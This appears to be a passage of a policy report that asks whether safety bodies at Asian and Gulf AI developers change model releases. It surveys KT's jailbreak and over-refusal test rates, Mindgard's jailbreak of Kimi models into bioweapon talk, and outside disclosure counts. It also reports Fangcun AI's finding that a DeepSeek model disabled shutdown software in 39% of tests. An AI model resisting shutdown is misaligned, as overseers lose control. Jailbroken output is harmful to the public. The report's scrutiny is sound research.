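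LG's AI Ethics Committee, which consists of internal executives, makes the final decision on ethical issues. As with DeepSeek's committee, a refusal would therefore come from both the safety body and management.

Some of LG's reviews also have little to do with dangerous capabilities. LG built an AI agent called EXAONE Nexus to trace legal risks in training data, and reports that it was accurate 81% of the time, compared with 64% for human lawyers. If Nexus led LG to drop a dataset, the next model would be different, but probably for copyright reasons.

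### How Naver's consultation works

Naver's process is called CHEC, short for Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethical Considerations. Naver introduced it in November 2022 to apply its AI ethics principles when developing services, according to Futurium's *AI for people*, a case study on a European Commission website.

The consultation starts while a service is being planned and continues after launch. Naver's policy staff discuss the service with its designers and developers, consider how it could affect society, and suggest improvements. The team then revises the service, and the policy staff use the case to make the principles more concrete. Naver contrasts this with "unilaterally inspecting the service".

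Park Woo-chul, an in-house lawyer who presented CHEC at a United Nations event in Geneva in December 2024, gave a practical reason for working this way. In a press release, NAVER (2024) quoted him as saying that ethics principles can become platitudes if the people applying them don't understand the situation on the ground. This is plausible, because a reviewer who joins at the planning stage can suggest a different design, while one who arrives in the last week before launch can do little except approve or object.

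A consultation produces no verdict that outsiders can count. If Naver's policy staff persuaded a team to drop a feature that guesses users' moods, the service could still launch on time, and the team might well regard the decision as its own. A consultation that the team ignored would look the same from outside.

Case studies describe this kind of process better than totals do, and Naver has published some. NAVER (2023) announced a report on cases from 2022, written with the Seoul National University AI Policy Initiative, a research group that also helped draft the principles. The Futurium case study covers CLOVA CareCall, a service that checks on people who need care by phoning them.

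CareCall is an application, so changes to it would not be changes to the release of HyperCLOVA X, Naver's general-purpose model. A consultation might change what the service asks an elderly person, how it handles a worrying answer or when it alerts a human, and these changes could matter a great deal to the people who receive the calls. The 2026 version of the process, CHEC 2.0, also applies to services, and Naver describes it as covering them from planning to evaluation after launch.

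Naver tests the general-purpose model separately. NAVER (2024) reported in August 2024 that its red team regularly attacked HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement. It did not publish results or describe a version that the red team had sent back. The number of areas measures how widely Naver tests, and it would be the same if the model failed in all 14.

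### KT's test results

KT's Responsible AI Center has published scores as well as methods. The *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025) compares the company's Mi:dm 2.0 Base model with three models from LG and Meta. The center gave all four models harmful prompts, to see whether they responded safely, and harmless prompts, to see whether they refused without good reason. It also tested them with about 30,000 prompts that used 38 known ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

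| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts not wrongly refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm 2.0 Base (KT) | 92.4% | 86.9% | 36.7% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B (LG) | 88.6% | 100% | 40.2% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (LG) | 81.5% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 73.5% | 100% | 41.8% |

KT's model was the safest of the four on these tests, though 36.7% of the attacks still worked. KT presents the results as good but gives no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether that rate was comfortably low enough for release, barely low enough, or irrelevant to the decision.

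The refusal rates in the middle column may reflect safety work. Mi:dm wrongly refused about 13% of the harmless prompts, while the other three models refused none. KT calls this a natural trade-off for the model's caution. If so, KT accepted a small reduction in capability in exchange for a safer model. But comparing Mi:dm with other companies' models is weaker evidence than comparing it with an earlier version would be, and the refusals could be an unintended side effect of clumsy training.

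KT also wrote the tests in the table. On two public Korean benchmarks, Mi:dm scored lower than the larger EXAONE model, with 83.6% against 87.5% on one and 81.4% against 90.0% on the other. KT argues that the first benchmark is too strict because it marks some neutral answers as wrong. Under a more lenient reading, Mi:dm would be "not unsafe" in 97.6% of cases. KT deserves some credit for publishing the lower scores, but its safety team does not look very independent when it disputes a benchmark's scoring in the company's favor.

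The results for the most serious dangers are hard to find in these figures. KT has a weapons risk category covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but reports its results together with those for privacy, copyright and illegal or unethical content. In that combined group, 40.8% of attacks on Mi:dm succeeded, a rate that does not distinguish leaking telephone numbers from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

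The center also supplies tools to KT's developers:

- A data-cleaning tool masks personal information and removes sentences with hate speech, profanity or sexual content before training.
- An evaluation tool lets development teams run the center's tests on their own models.
- SafetyGuard blocks malicious prompts and harmful answers while a service is running.

The first tool filters data, so it can alter a general-purpose model. SafetyGuard alters the service around a model but not the model itself. The evaluation tool is consistent with a center that helps developers judge their own work. If a team used it to find a problem, fixed the model and launched a week later, the center would have had some influence on the release without deciding on it.

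KT's report says that companies often treat responsible AI as optional, and sometimes give it a lower priority to improve performance or keep to a schedule. This is a description of the industry, and the report does not give an example from KT.

### Changes required by a regulator

The record of South Korea's privacy regulator is more specific than these reports. Digital Today reports that the Personal Information Protection Commission examined Naver's AI Tab, a search service that can use a person's past activity, age group and interests to personalise its answers. The commission concluded that Naver could operate it legally if it carried out three agreed measures, which included clearly telling users that they could refuse this use of their data and disclosing its practices in its privacy policy.

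Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* reports that the commission had inspected four providers of other AI applications in June 2024. It recommended improvements to businesses including SK Telecom, which runs an assistant called A., and Snow, a Naver subsidiary.

Outsiders know which service was involved in the AI Tab case, what had to be done and who required it. If a company published the same facts about a decision by its own ethics committee, that would meet the fourth step of evidence, which requires showing that a named body made the decision.

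But the body was a regulator and the changes concerned privacy in applications, so they are not evidence that Naver's or SK Telecom's internal reviewers altered anything. If a later Naver report listed better privacy controls in AI Tab among the company's safety achievements, a reader who had missed the commission's decision might credit them to the AI Safety Center.

### What Chinese signatories had to report

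According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, asked the Chinese companies that signed the industry alliance's safety commitments in December 2024 to report their progress by 15 March 2025. It asked how each company had organised its safety team and which datasets it used for safety tests. It also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risks, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

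Concordia AI, the consultancy that later tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek, took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious about the commitments, even though they have no binding enforcement. The deadline was less than three months after the companies signed, which suggests some urgency.

If Z.ai, MiniMax or ByteDance described its safety team in its answers, outsiders might learn which body in the company decides on a release.

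Companies' answers to CAICT's request would not show whether a team had ever changed a model. According to Concordia AI, the request included questions about team structures, datasets and methods. CAICT's aim was to compile good practice for the industry. A company could answer fully by describing a team of 30 people and a test set of 50,000 questions. To learn about outcomes, CAICT would have to ask how many models failed the tests and what happened to those models.

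Annual reports, sustainability reports and listing documents may give figures on ethics committees. If a company reports that its committee reviewed 200 projects, readers also need to know how many it sent back and what counted as a project. An ethics committee at a large technology group may spend most of its time on facial recognition, advertising or the use of customer data, and a single decision to refuse a language model would be more relevant here than corrections to dozens of advertising tools.

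CAICT also collects the answers as an organisation under a ministry, which could make a company more candid than it is with the public, or more careful. The company might admit a problem if it expected help with a technical standard, or hide one if it expected trouble with its regulator.

### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 gave companies that had signed the Seoul commitments an occasion to report their progress. Six of the seventeen developers had signed, but only Naver and G42 had published frameworks for severe risks by the time METR compiled its list, apparently in early 2025.

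G42 released its framework less than a week before the summit, so it could present the framework there but no record of decisions made under it. LG, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, presented its count of 229 risks in 70 projects.

In the Chinese contribution that Concordia AI describes, universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety & Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes elsewhere. The founding members that Concordia AI lists include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, but none of the seven Chinese developers. The companies' answers to CAICT were not due for another month, so they probably came too late for the Paris summit.

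A year later, in New Delhi, G42 signed a preliminary agreement with Credo AI, an American company that sells AI governance software. Essaid reports that the two companies would work on risk-monitoring tools, policy design and education for governments and businesses. The tools might one day help a reviewer block a model's release, but the agreement includes no decision about any model.

Jackson's remarks at the signing suggest that G42 wants governance to make deployment easier. He said that when a company builds trust into a system from the start, "innovation accelerates, deployment is smoother and adoption happens faster". That may be true, and it is a sensible message for potential customers, but it gives G42 little reason to publicize cases in which its committees slowed a deployment.

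LG published its report on 2025 during the week of the New Delhi summit and also promoted an AI ethics course it was developing with UNESCO. The course was due on Coursera in the first half of 2026, with more than 120 examples of good practice from 37 countries. LG AI Research said the course would draw on the institute's own impact assessments. Outsiders would learn more about LG's reviewers from a worked example from one of those assessments, showing the original plan, the objection and the revised project, than from the total of 219 risks.

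## Outside counts of safety disclosures and responses to outside tests

Developers decide what goes into their reports. Outsiders can partly make up for this by counting the safety results in the documents published with each model. They can also test a model, report any faults to the developer and watch what happens next.

### SemiAnalysis's count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported how often nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

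Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site, describes the method. The researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded when each first became public, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about a particular model. It could concern harmful output, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

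General statements did not count. For example, DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models mentions safety evaluations, adversarial tests and internal systems for managing risk, but these statements don't show how a given model did on a given test.

Press reports of the count state that 3.6% of releases had published results, nine had a result at launch, and 813 had no disclosure. Sorting the releases into four groups reconciles these figures.

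| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A specific result, presumably published later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither a specific result nor a complete absence of disclosure | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first two groups add up to the 31 releases behind the 3.6%. The 13 in the third group are left after subtracting the 31 and the 813 from the total. The press accounts do not describe these 13, but they probably came with a safety statement too general to count, or with a result that the researchers could not match to one model.

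### How the method affects the percentage

SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not extend the main model's result to the others. A developer that launched a family of eight models and published a thorough safety test of only the largest would score one out of eight, while a developer that launched a single model with the same test would score one out of one.

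Counting model families instead of releases could raise the overall percentage considerably. If, for illustration, the 857 releases belonged to 200 families and each of the 31 results came from a different family, about 15% of families would have a result. That would still be low, but four times the published figure. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies' safety, because the companies name and divide their models differently.

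Staged releases cause another difficulty. If SemiAnalysis dated a model from its first public appearance, it would count as late any test published after the hosted launch but before the release of the weights. Yet a test is most useful in that period to a safety body that decides on weights, because the developer cannot undo their release.

The count stops at 15 September, so it includes only one of the four flagship releases that came with announced cyber-safety measures, GLM-5.3. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, Tencent's final Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max launched after that date.

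According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more relevant to release decisions than the overall percentage because a red line on catastrophic risks would depend on such tests. A developer could join the group of 31 by publishing a test for offensive language, which would be unlikely to stop a flagship model's release.

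### What follows from a missing or published result

The lack of published results is only weak evidence that a company did not test its models. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, notes that the count measures public disclosure, not whether the companies tested internally. There is some evidence that at least one of them did. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before releases but does not mention the tests. That claim is poor evidence by itself, but it agrees with the 2025 newspaper report that DeepSeek had completed a frontier-risk evaluation and kept the results private.

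Chinese developers also have little legal reason to publish safety results. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A new version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but SemiAnalysis says it imposes no duties tied to what a model can do. Publication is therefore mostly voluntary, and companies will be more inclined to publish results that make their models look safe.

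A published result shows that someone ran a test, but not that a bad score would have stopped the release. To judge that, an outsider would want to know what score the developer required, whether it set that score before the test, and who could act on a failure. The KT report gives detailed attack rates but none of this information.

The count also leaves out any model that a safety body permanently blocked. A company that blocked two dangerous models and released ten safe ones without safety documents would score zero out of ten.

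SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers comparable to the 3.6%. Several of them publish long system cards for their main models, but American developers also release small models, variants and research models, so their percentage under the same rules could be much lower than those system cards suggest.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts used public documents and a company survey to grade nine companies, three of them Chinese, on 37 indicators.

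| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, July 2026 | D- | D- | F |
| Score, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Score, December 2025 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F |

The F grades for risk assessment are the most relevant here because that category covers tests for dangerous capabilities, independent review of those tests and outside testing before deployment. The experts were supposed to grade companies' actions rather than their promises, but an unpublished test would earn little credit unless the company described it in the survey.

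Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer that survey. Z.ai answered the survey, which included six questions on outside testing before deployment and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. These gave Z.ai a good opportunity to explain who decides on its releases, but the institute found no clear governance structure at the company and recommended that it publish one.

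The institute describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one in the Qwen model team and the other in the company's security team. So the unnamed "internal experts" who reviewed Qwen4-Max in November may have come from the security team, which would make them somewhat more independent than reviewers from the team that built the model.

All three companies scored lower than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and DeepSeek's score fell by more than half. This is weak evidence that the companies had become less careful, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and the experts chose how to weight the indicators. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek published its risk policy. The next edition should show whether the experts give DeepSeek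 credit for having a written rule or wait until it has used the rule to decide a release.

The index also suggests that better disclosure would not necessarily show who decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind has a published framework and a much higher score, 2.01, but the institute could not determine which of its internal bodies can halt a deployment independently of executives. OpenAI has a named Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can override it, a power the institute urged the company to remove. The existence of a named committee at a Chinese, Gulf or Korean developer therefore doesn't show that the committee has the final say over releases.

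### Tests and surveys from inside China

CAICT, the think tank that asked Chinese signatories about their safety teams, also published evaluations of 15 models in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Nine of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, so it presumably rated the other two higher.

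ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it has reported. If those two models were named, outsiders could check whether their developers had changed or replaced them. The developers may have learned their own scores and acted on them, but the public would see only a new version of a model.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT updated its safety benchmark in February 2026 and extended it to frontier risks. If CAICT published results under the models' names, outside observers could learn more from them than from another round of questions about team structures.

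Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In an early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell in at least some areas. Because the index comes from outside measurements, a fall would be visible even if the companies published nothing. The companies may have strengthened their safeguards between releases.

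A fall in the index does not show that a developer altered a release. The index compares one model with a later one, and the later model may have turned out safer without any change to the developer's plans. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know that the developer had planned to release something riskier. The government's content tests also push companies to train their models to refuse more, so a regulator could be responsible for part of the improvement.

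Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had set that threshold itself, so no developer had promised to stop there.

In October the newsletter also mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance. The department may have the power to make decisions, but the mention doesn't include an example of one.

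### Korea and the Gulf

SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute did not cover any of the ten Korean and Gulf developers, but some of these developers' published documents would meet SemiAnalysis's rule. KT's scores for Mi:dm 2.0 Base and LG's safety score for K-EXAONE are specific results for named models. Naver's and G42's descriptions of their red teaming would not count, because they contain no results.

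KT and LG have each published at least one result of a kind that SemiAnalysis found for only 31 Chinese releases. These results make the companies' testing more visible, but they don't show how much power the safety bodies have, because neither score comes with an account of a model that someone sent back for changes.

### Mindgard's notice to Moonshot

Outside reports of faults are better evidence of how a developer reacts than counts of safety disclosures, because the company may not have known about a fault before the report but did afterward.

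In July 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, got two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to bypass their safety rules. Ghosh reports in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas. The test showed that the safeguards had failed, but Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work in practice.

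Mindgard warned Moonshot on 27 July, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. That was also Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3. If K3 Swarm runs on the same weights, as its name suggests, the warning came too late for Moonshot to do much about the weights without missing that deadline.

bdnews24 reported the findings on 30 September in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), about nine weeks after Moonshot learned of them. According to Ghosh, Moonshot told the BBC about an internal review and said it was talking to Mindgard. It did not reject the findings and said it welcomed third-party testing, but it criticised Mindgard's decision to publish. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, defended the decision, citing the July notice and saying that key details of the method had stayed private.

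Neither Ghosh nor Ynet mentions a withdrawn model, a completed fix or a safety body in charge of the review. An "internal review" could be done by a standing committee with the power to suspend a model, or by two engineers who read Mindgard's email. Ynet also reports that Mindgard had not confirmed that it was satisfied with Moonshot's answers.

Moonshot may have made fixes without announcing them. Mindgard said the jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computing resources and reach the internet. Moonshot can fix that kind of vulnerability on its own servers, and it has an obvious interest in doing so, whatever its safety staff think. It can also block harmful requests on its hosted service. Neither measure would change the copies of its open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

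The next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out about three months after the notice with reduced cyber capability. Moonshot's stated reason for the reduction was about cyberattacks, while the public criticism was mainly about biological weapons and assassinations, so the reduction may not have been a response to Mindgard.

Mindgard could partly resolve this by repeating its July test on the current hosted service and on the downloaded weights of K3.1 Pro. If both fail in the same way, the review changed little that matters. If only the hosted service resists, Moonshot probably added a filter. If the downloaded weights also resist, something in training changed, although it would still be unclear who asked for the change.

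### Government tests of Kimi K3

The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities before Moonshot published the model's weights, so their findings had a much better chance of affecting an irreversible decision than Mindgard's notice did.

Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that K3 performed significantly below the most recent American frontier models. K3 also completed a simulated network attack, so the assessment was only partly reassuring. Moonshot published the weights on schedule and is not known to have changed anything in response.

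This does not show that Moonshot ignored a warning. The company later said its standard for K3.1 Pro was not to extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and by that standard the finding was a reason to release K3. A safety team at Moonshot could have read the assessment, compared K3 with the American models and approved the release, or nobody there may have considered it. The weights would have appeared on the same day in either case, and Moonshot has not named anyone who made the decision.

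Moonshot would have faced a harder test if K3 had been found to be well ahead of every other model. Publishing the weights on schedule would then have gone against that standard, and postponing them would have been good evidence that safety results could affect its plans.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek received outside findings from two Chinese groups in autumn 2026. Fangcun AI tested one of its models in October without the company's help, and Concordia AI published its commissioned evaluation of V4 Pro in late November. The Macau newspaper Hoje Macau reported in its headline that a DeepSeek model had got past attempts to deactivate it.

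A result like that bears directly on loss of control, one of the four risks in the policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December. The policy came out only days after Concordia's report, and one that detailed probably took longer than that to prepare. But DeepSeek could have seen Concordia's results well before they became public, so they may have influenced the text.

There is no public record of DeepSeek withdrawing or patching the tested models because of these findings, and it has not named a body that reviewed the findings. The policy gives the ethics committee, which would be the natural body to do so, a role in approving weights, but the version of V4 Pro that Concordia tested had already been out since August.

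DeepSeek agreed not to veto Concordia's findings, which makes them more believable but does not oblige the company to act on them. If DeepSeek commissions the same tests before its next release, the new model card should contain the results. Outsiders could then compare those results with the company's stated reasons for releasing the weights.

### The missing Korean and Gulf cases

No Gulf developer is publicly known to have withdrawn or patched a named model after an outside test. In the nearest Korean case, KT incidentally became an outside tester of LG when it compared its own model with two of LG's EXAONE 3.5 models. More than 40% of its attacks on each model succeeded.

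LG is not known to have responded. It had little reason to, because KT wanted to show how its own model compared, not to report a fault, and LG had already released newer models.

| Outside finding | Timing | Known change to the model | Safety body named in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Notice on the day the K3 weights were due | None; Moonshot announced an internal review | No |
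| British and American institutes on Kimi K3 | Before the weights came out | None; Moonshot kept to its schedule | No |
| Fangcun AI and Concordia AI on DeepSeek models | After release | None | No |
| KT on two EXAONE 3.5 models | After release | None | No |

Outsiders with legal power have had more visible results, as Disney did with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and South Korea's privacy regulator did with Naver's AI Tab. Mindgard, Fangcun AI and KT could only publish their findings. A developer can respond to published findings with a quiet fix, a long review or nothing, and outsiders may be unable to tell which for several months.

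## Interviews, job postings and why internal decisions stay hidden

Employees of these companies know things that no model card or outside test can reveal. To help attribute a change in a release to a safety body, an interview would need to identify the model, an objection to releasing it, and the person or group that ruled on the objection. An executive may sincerely warn that AI is becoming dangerous without giving any of these details.

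### Yao Shunyu in Hong Kong

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned about the cyber and biological abilities of AI models at a scientific symposium in Hong Kong in November 2026, days after Tencent launched Hy4. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, he also said that every company that releases its models openly, Chinese or not, needs to take safety and security seriously. He expected biological risks to be harder to control than cyber risks because legitimate research is harder to separate from misuse in biology.

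Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Yao prefers a mix of open-weight and closed models because it would strengthen defences. Its example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which used an open Chinese model against a cyberattack after closed American models refused to help. A safety body that blocks the release of a model's weights may therefore also take a tool away from defenders.

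These remarks express general concern about risk and don't describe how Tencent approved Hy4, although Yao would be a good person to ask. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Tencent appointed him in December 2025 to a post under the chief executive's office, reporting directly to the company's president, Martin Lau. He also heads the language-model department. He could take an objection directly to Lau, but he is also responsible for building the models. If Yao had asked for Hy4's cyber filter, this would be evidence of a cautious development team, not of a safety body with power over it.

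Tencent's statements about biology come closer to describing a release decision. An ninh Thủ đô reports that Hy4's biological ability was well below Tencent's own high-risk threshold. According to Inc. Russia, Tencent limited this ability so that the model could not turn its basic knowledge into practical laboratory protocols.

If Hy4 simply scored below the threshold, nobody had to change it, but if Tencent deliberately limited the ability, it altered the release, possibly because of the threshold. The Reuters report by Sunil and Baptista fits the first explanation better, since it describes a test result and mentions no biological filter. Yao could clear this up by explaining who set the threshold and whether any earlier version of Hy4 had crossed it.

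### A memo from Z.ai's founder

*Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, describes a memo that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, sent to staff in July 2026. Tang argued that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers, and he wanted to make frontier capabilities "as open and widely accessible as possible". About a month later, the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

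A founder's memo to his staff is better evidence of what he thinks than a press release, though Tang may have expected this one to leak. He may also have been writing partly for officials, since the memo came just after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

The memo makes Z.ai's safety explanation for the GLM-5.3 delay a little more believable, because a company whose founder had just argued for wide access was unlikely to invent a safety concern for appearances. It also suggests that anyone at Z.ai who wanted a long delay would have had to persuade a founder with strong views on openness. The two-week delay could have been a compromise, but no public account describes such a disagreement.

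Tang also wrote that for two years Z.ai would not pursue quick profits from AI applications, which slightly weakens the theory that the company held back the weights to sell early access. But Z.ai had announced a $4 billion share sale in Hong Kong and plans to list in Shanghai, so it had good reason to care about revenue.

### Statements from the other developers

Moonshot's stated aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more specific than Yao's or Tang's remarks because it concerns one model and one kind of risk, but Moonshot has not said who adopted the aim.

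DeepSeek did not immediately comment when The Straits Times reported Fangcun AI's finding that a DeepSeek model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a shutdown warning. The rate was only 2% when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. An interviewer could ask whether DeepSeek's staff had seen the same behaviour before release, and whether anyone had considered it serious enough to delay the release.

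Park Woo-chul's remarks on Naver's consultations, Andrew Jackson's remarks on governance at G42 and LG's account of its task force are all general. The three companies could say, without revealing trade secrets, whether a reviewer ever made them postpone a model that the development team considered ready.

### How to read a safety job posting

A job posting can contain details that a company would not think to include in a safety report. The duties show what work the company wants done, and the reporting line shows whose approval the new employee would need. Any mention of approving releases would be the most relevant detail here.

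Suppose ByteDance advertised for a specialist in its new safety department to "test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities and advise on launch". The posting would suggest that the company planned to test models before release, which is useful to know about a developer that publishes few results. It would not show that the specialist could stop a launch. Even if the posting said "approve launches", outsiders would not know whether the specialist's decision held when a product manager disagreed.

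The reporting line matters for the same reason. A tester who reports to the head of model development must raise an objection with the person whose schedule it could delay, while one who reports to the general counsel or the board can raise it with them instead. A chief executive may still overrule the tester in either case.

A job posting shows only that a company intended to hire. The company may have failed to find anyone, cancelled the position or copied the description from an American laboratory. If the posting disappears, outsiders can't tell which of these happened. If the company fills the position, the new employee may start after the next flagship model is released.

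The date of a job posting can make it more useful as evidence. If a company advertised for biological-risk testers six months before it delayed a model over biological risk, the posting would show that its concern predated the delay. That would be fairly good evidence that the company didn't invent the concern as a last-minute excuse, but weak evidence that the testers caused the delay.

### Laws that require filing but not publication

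A law that requires companies to report safety work to a regulator may not require them to make it public. Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. Companies must submit the results to the science ministry, but the article does not require them to publish those results.

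The Act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Even the largest Chinese training runs fall well short of that, and Korean developers have generally trained smaller models, so the duty probably doesn't apply to any current Korean model. Even if it did, the ministry might learn about a blocked release without the public finding out.

China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, are more relevant to the kind of committee DeepSeek has described. They require companies whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee meets that minimum, so the company may have designed it partly to comply.

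Under the measures, a committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. The company registers the committee on a national platform and submits a report on the committee's work every year. These annual reports could contain the counts of changed and refused projects that are missing from the companies' public reports, but the measures do not require companies to publish the annual reports. The measures apply to research activities, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights counts as one.

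They also call for members from outside the organisation. If DeepSeek's committee follows this rule, at least one non-employee may take part in its decisions. That person could be a valuable witness, but would probably have a duty of confidentiality.

China's registration system for AI services works in a similar way. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news service, summarises a paper on Chinese AI regulation. According to that summary, the registry had reached 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025 and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month. Regulators publish approvals mainly in periodic lists, but often give rejected applicants very little explanation.

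If a service is missing from the list, outsiders can't tell whether regulators rejected it, the application is still pending, or the company never applied. A company might not have applied because a safety committee had already stopped the model. The records from Chinese developers' content tests and export registration also go to officials rather than the public.

Mint notes that the Chinese government imposes many safeguards itself instead of relying on voluntary commitments. A Chinese company may therefore explain a risky model in detail to an official and see no reason to do so publicly. According to MEXC, DeepSeek and Alibaba have argued that leading AI companies should adopt independent verification and be more transparent. DeepSeek has since taken a step towards each.

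### China's AI safety association

A government institute that tests models, like those in Britain and the United States, could provide evidence by comparing what a developer did with what the tests found. China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, announced at the Paris summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it did not test frontier models itself or impose binding safety requirements on developers. It mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government.

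The association is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. In 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It may have gained resources since then. AI Frontiers describes it as closer to "an engagement platform" than to the model-testing institute some observers expected after the Communist Party called in 2024 for an "AI safety supervision system".

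Several of the association's members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, test models. Singer and colleagues write that the quality and nature of these tests are sometimes unclear. A member could learn something important about a model, but the association's role would not give that member access to the developer's internal decisions or the power to demand an explanation.

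The association also helped renew the December 2024 safety commitments at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. DeepSeek still published a detailed risk policy a year and a half later, so whether a company signs joint commitments seems to be a poor guide to what it will publish by itself.

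### Owners and leaks

What a company has to disclose depends partly on who owns it. DeepSeek is privately held and has no public shareholders to inform. Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai are listed, and listed companies generally have to disclose events that could greatly affect their share price. That might include cancelling a flagship model, but probably not a two-week delay or a decision not to release a model that investors had never heard of.

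State owners and investors can ask about internal decisions in private. Tang founded Z.ai with state backing and says its founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes. The Abu Dhabi government owns TII, and the Saudi state backs Humain. If a safety body at one of these organisations blocked a model, the state might know without the public finding out.

Leaks have revealed some internal information. The memo that Bloomberg saw was about a general position. Chang and Hsiao report that the 2025 leak about DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluation did not reveal the evaluation's scope or timing. Neither leak included a decision about a particular model.

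A former member of a safety body could provide evidence that it altered a release, and would be most convincing with a dated document. Without one, it would be hard to tell an accurate account from the complaint of someone who lost an argument. Former employees may also stay silent because they signed confidentiality agreements or hope to work for another company in the same small industry.

### The cost of admitting that a model was too dangerous

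Chang and Hsiao cite Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. She says American developers publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, while Chinese developers tend to avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors in China are reluctant to accept a model that looks risky.

This explanation was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Z.ai drew attention to GLM-5.3's unexpected cyber ability when it launched the model in August 2026, and Moonshot later published a score for a more dangerous version of its model. Both companies seem to have decided that admitting some danger was acceptable, perhaps because it also advertised their models' capabilities. But they were about to release those models, whereas a company that cancels a model has spent the money on training and has nothing to sell.

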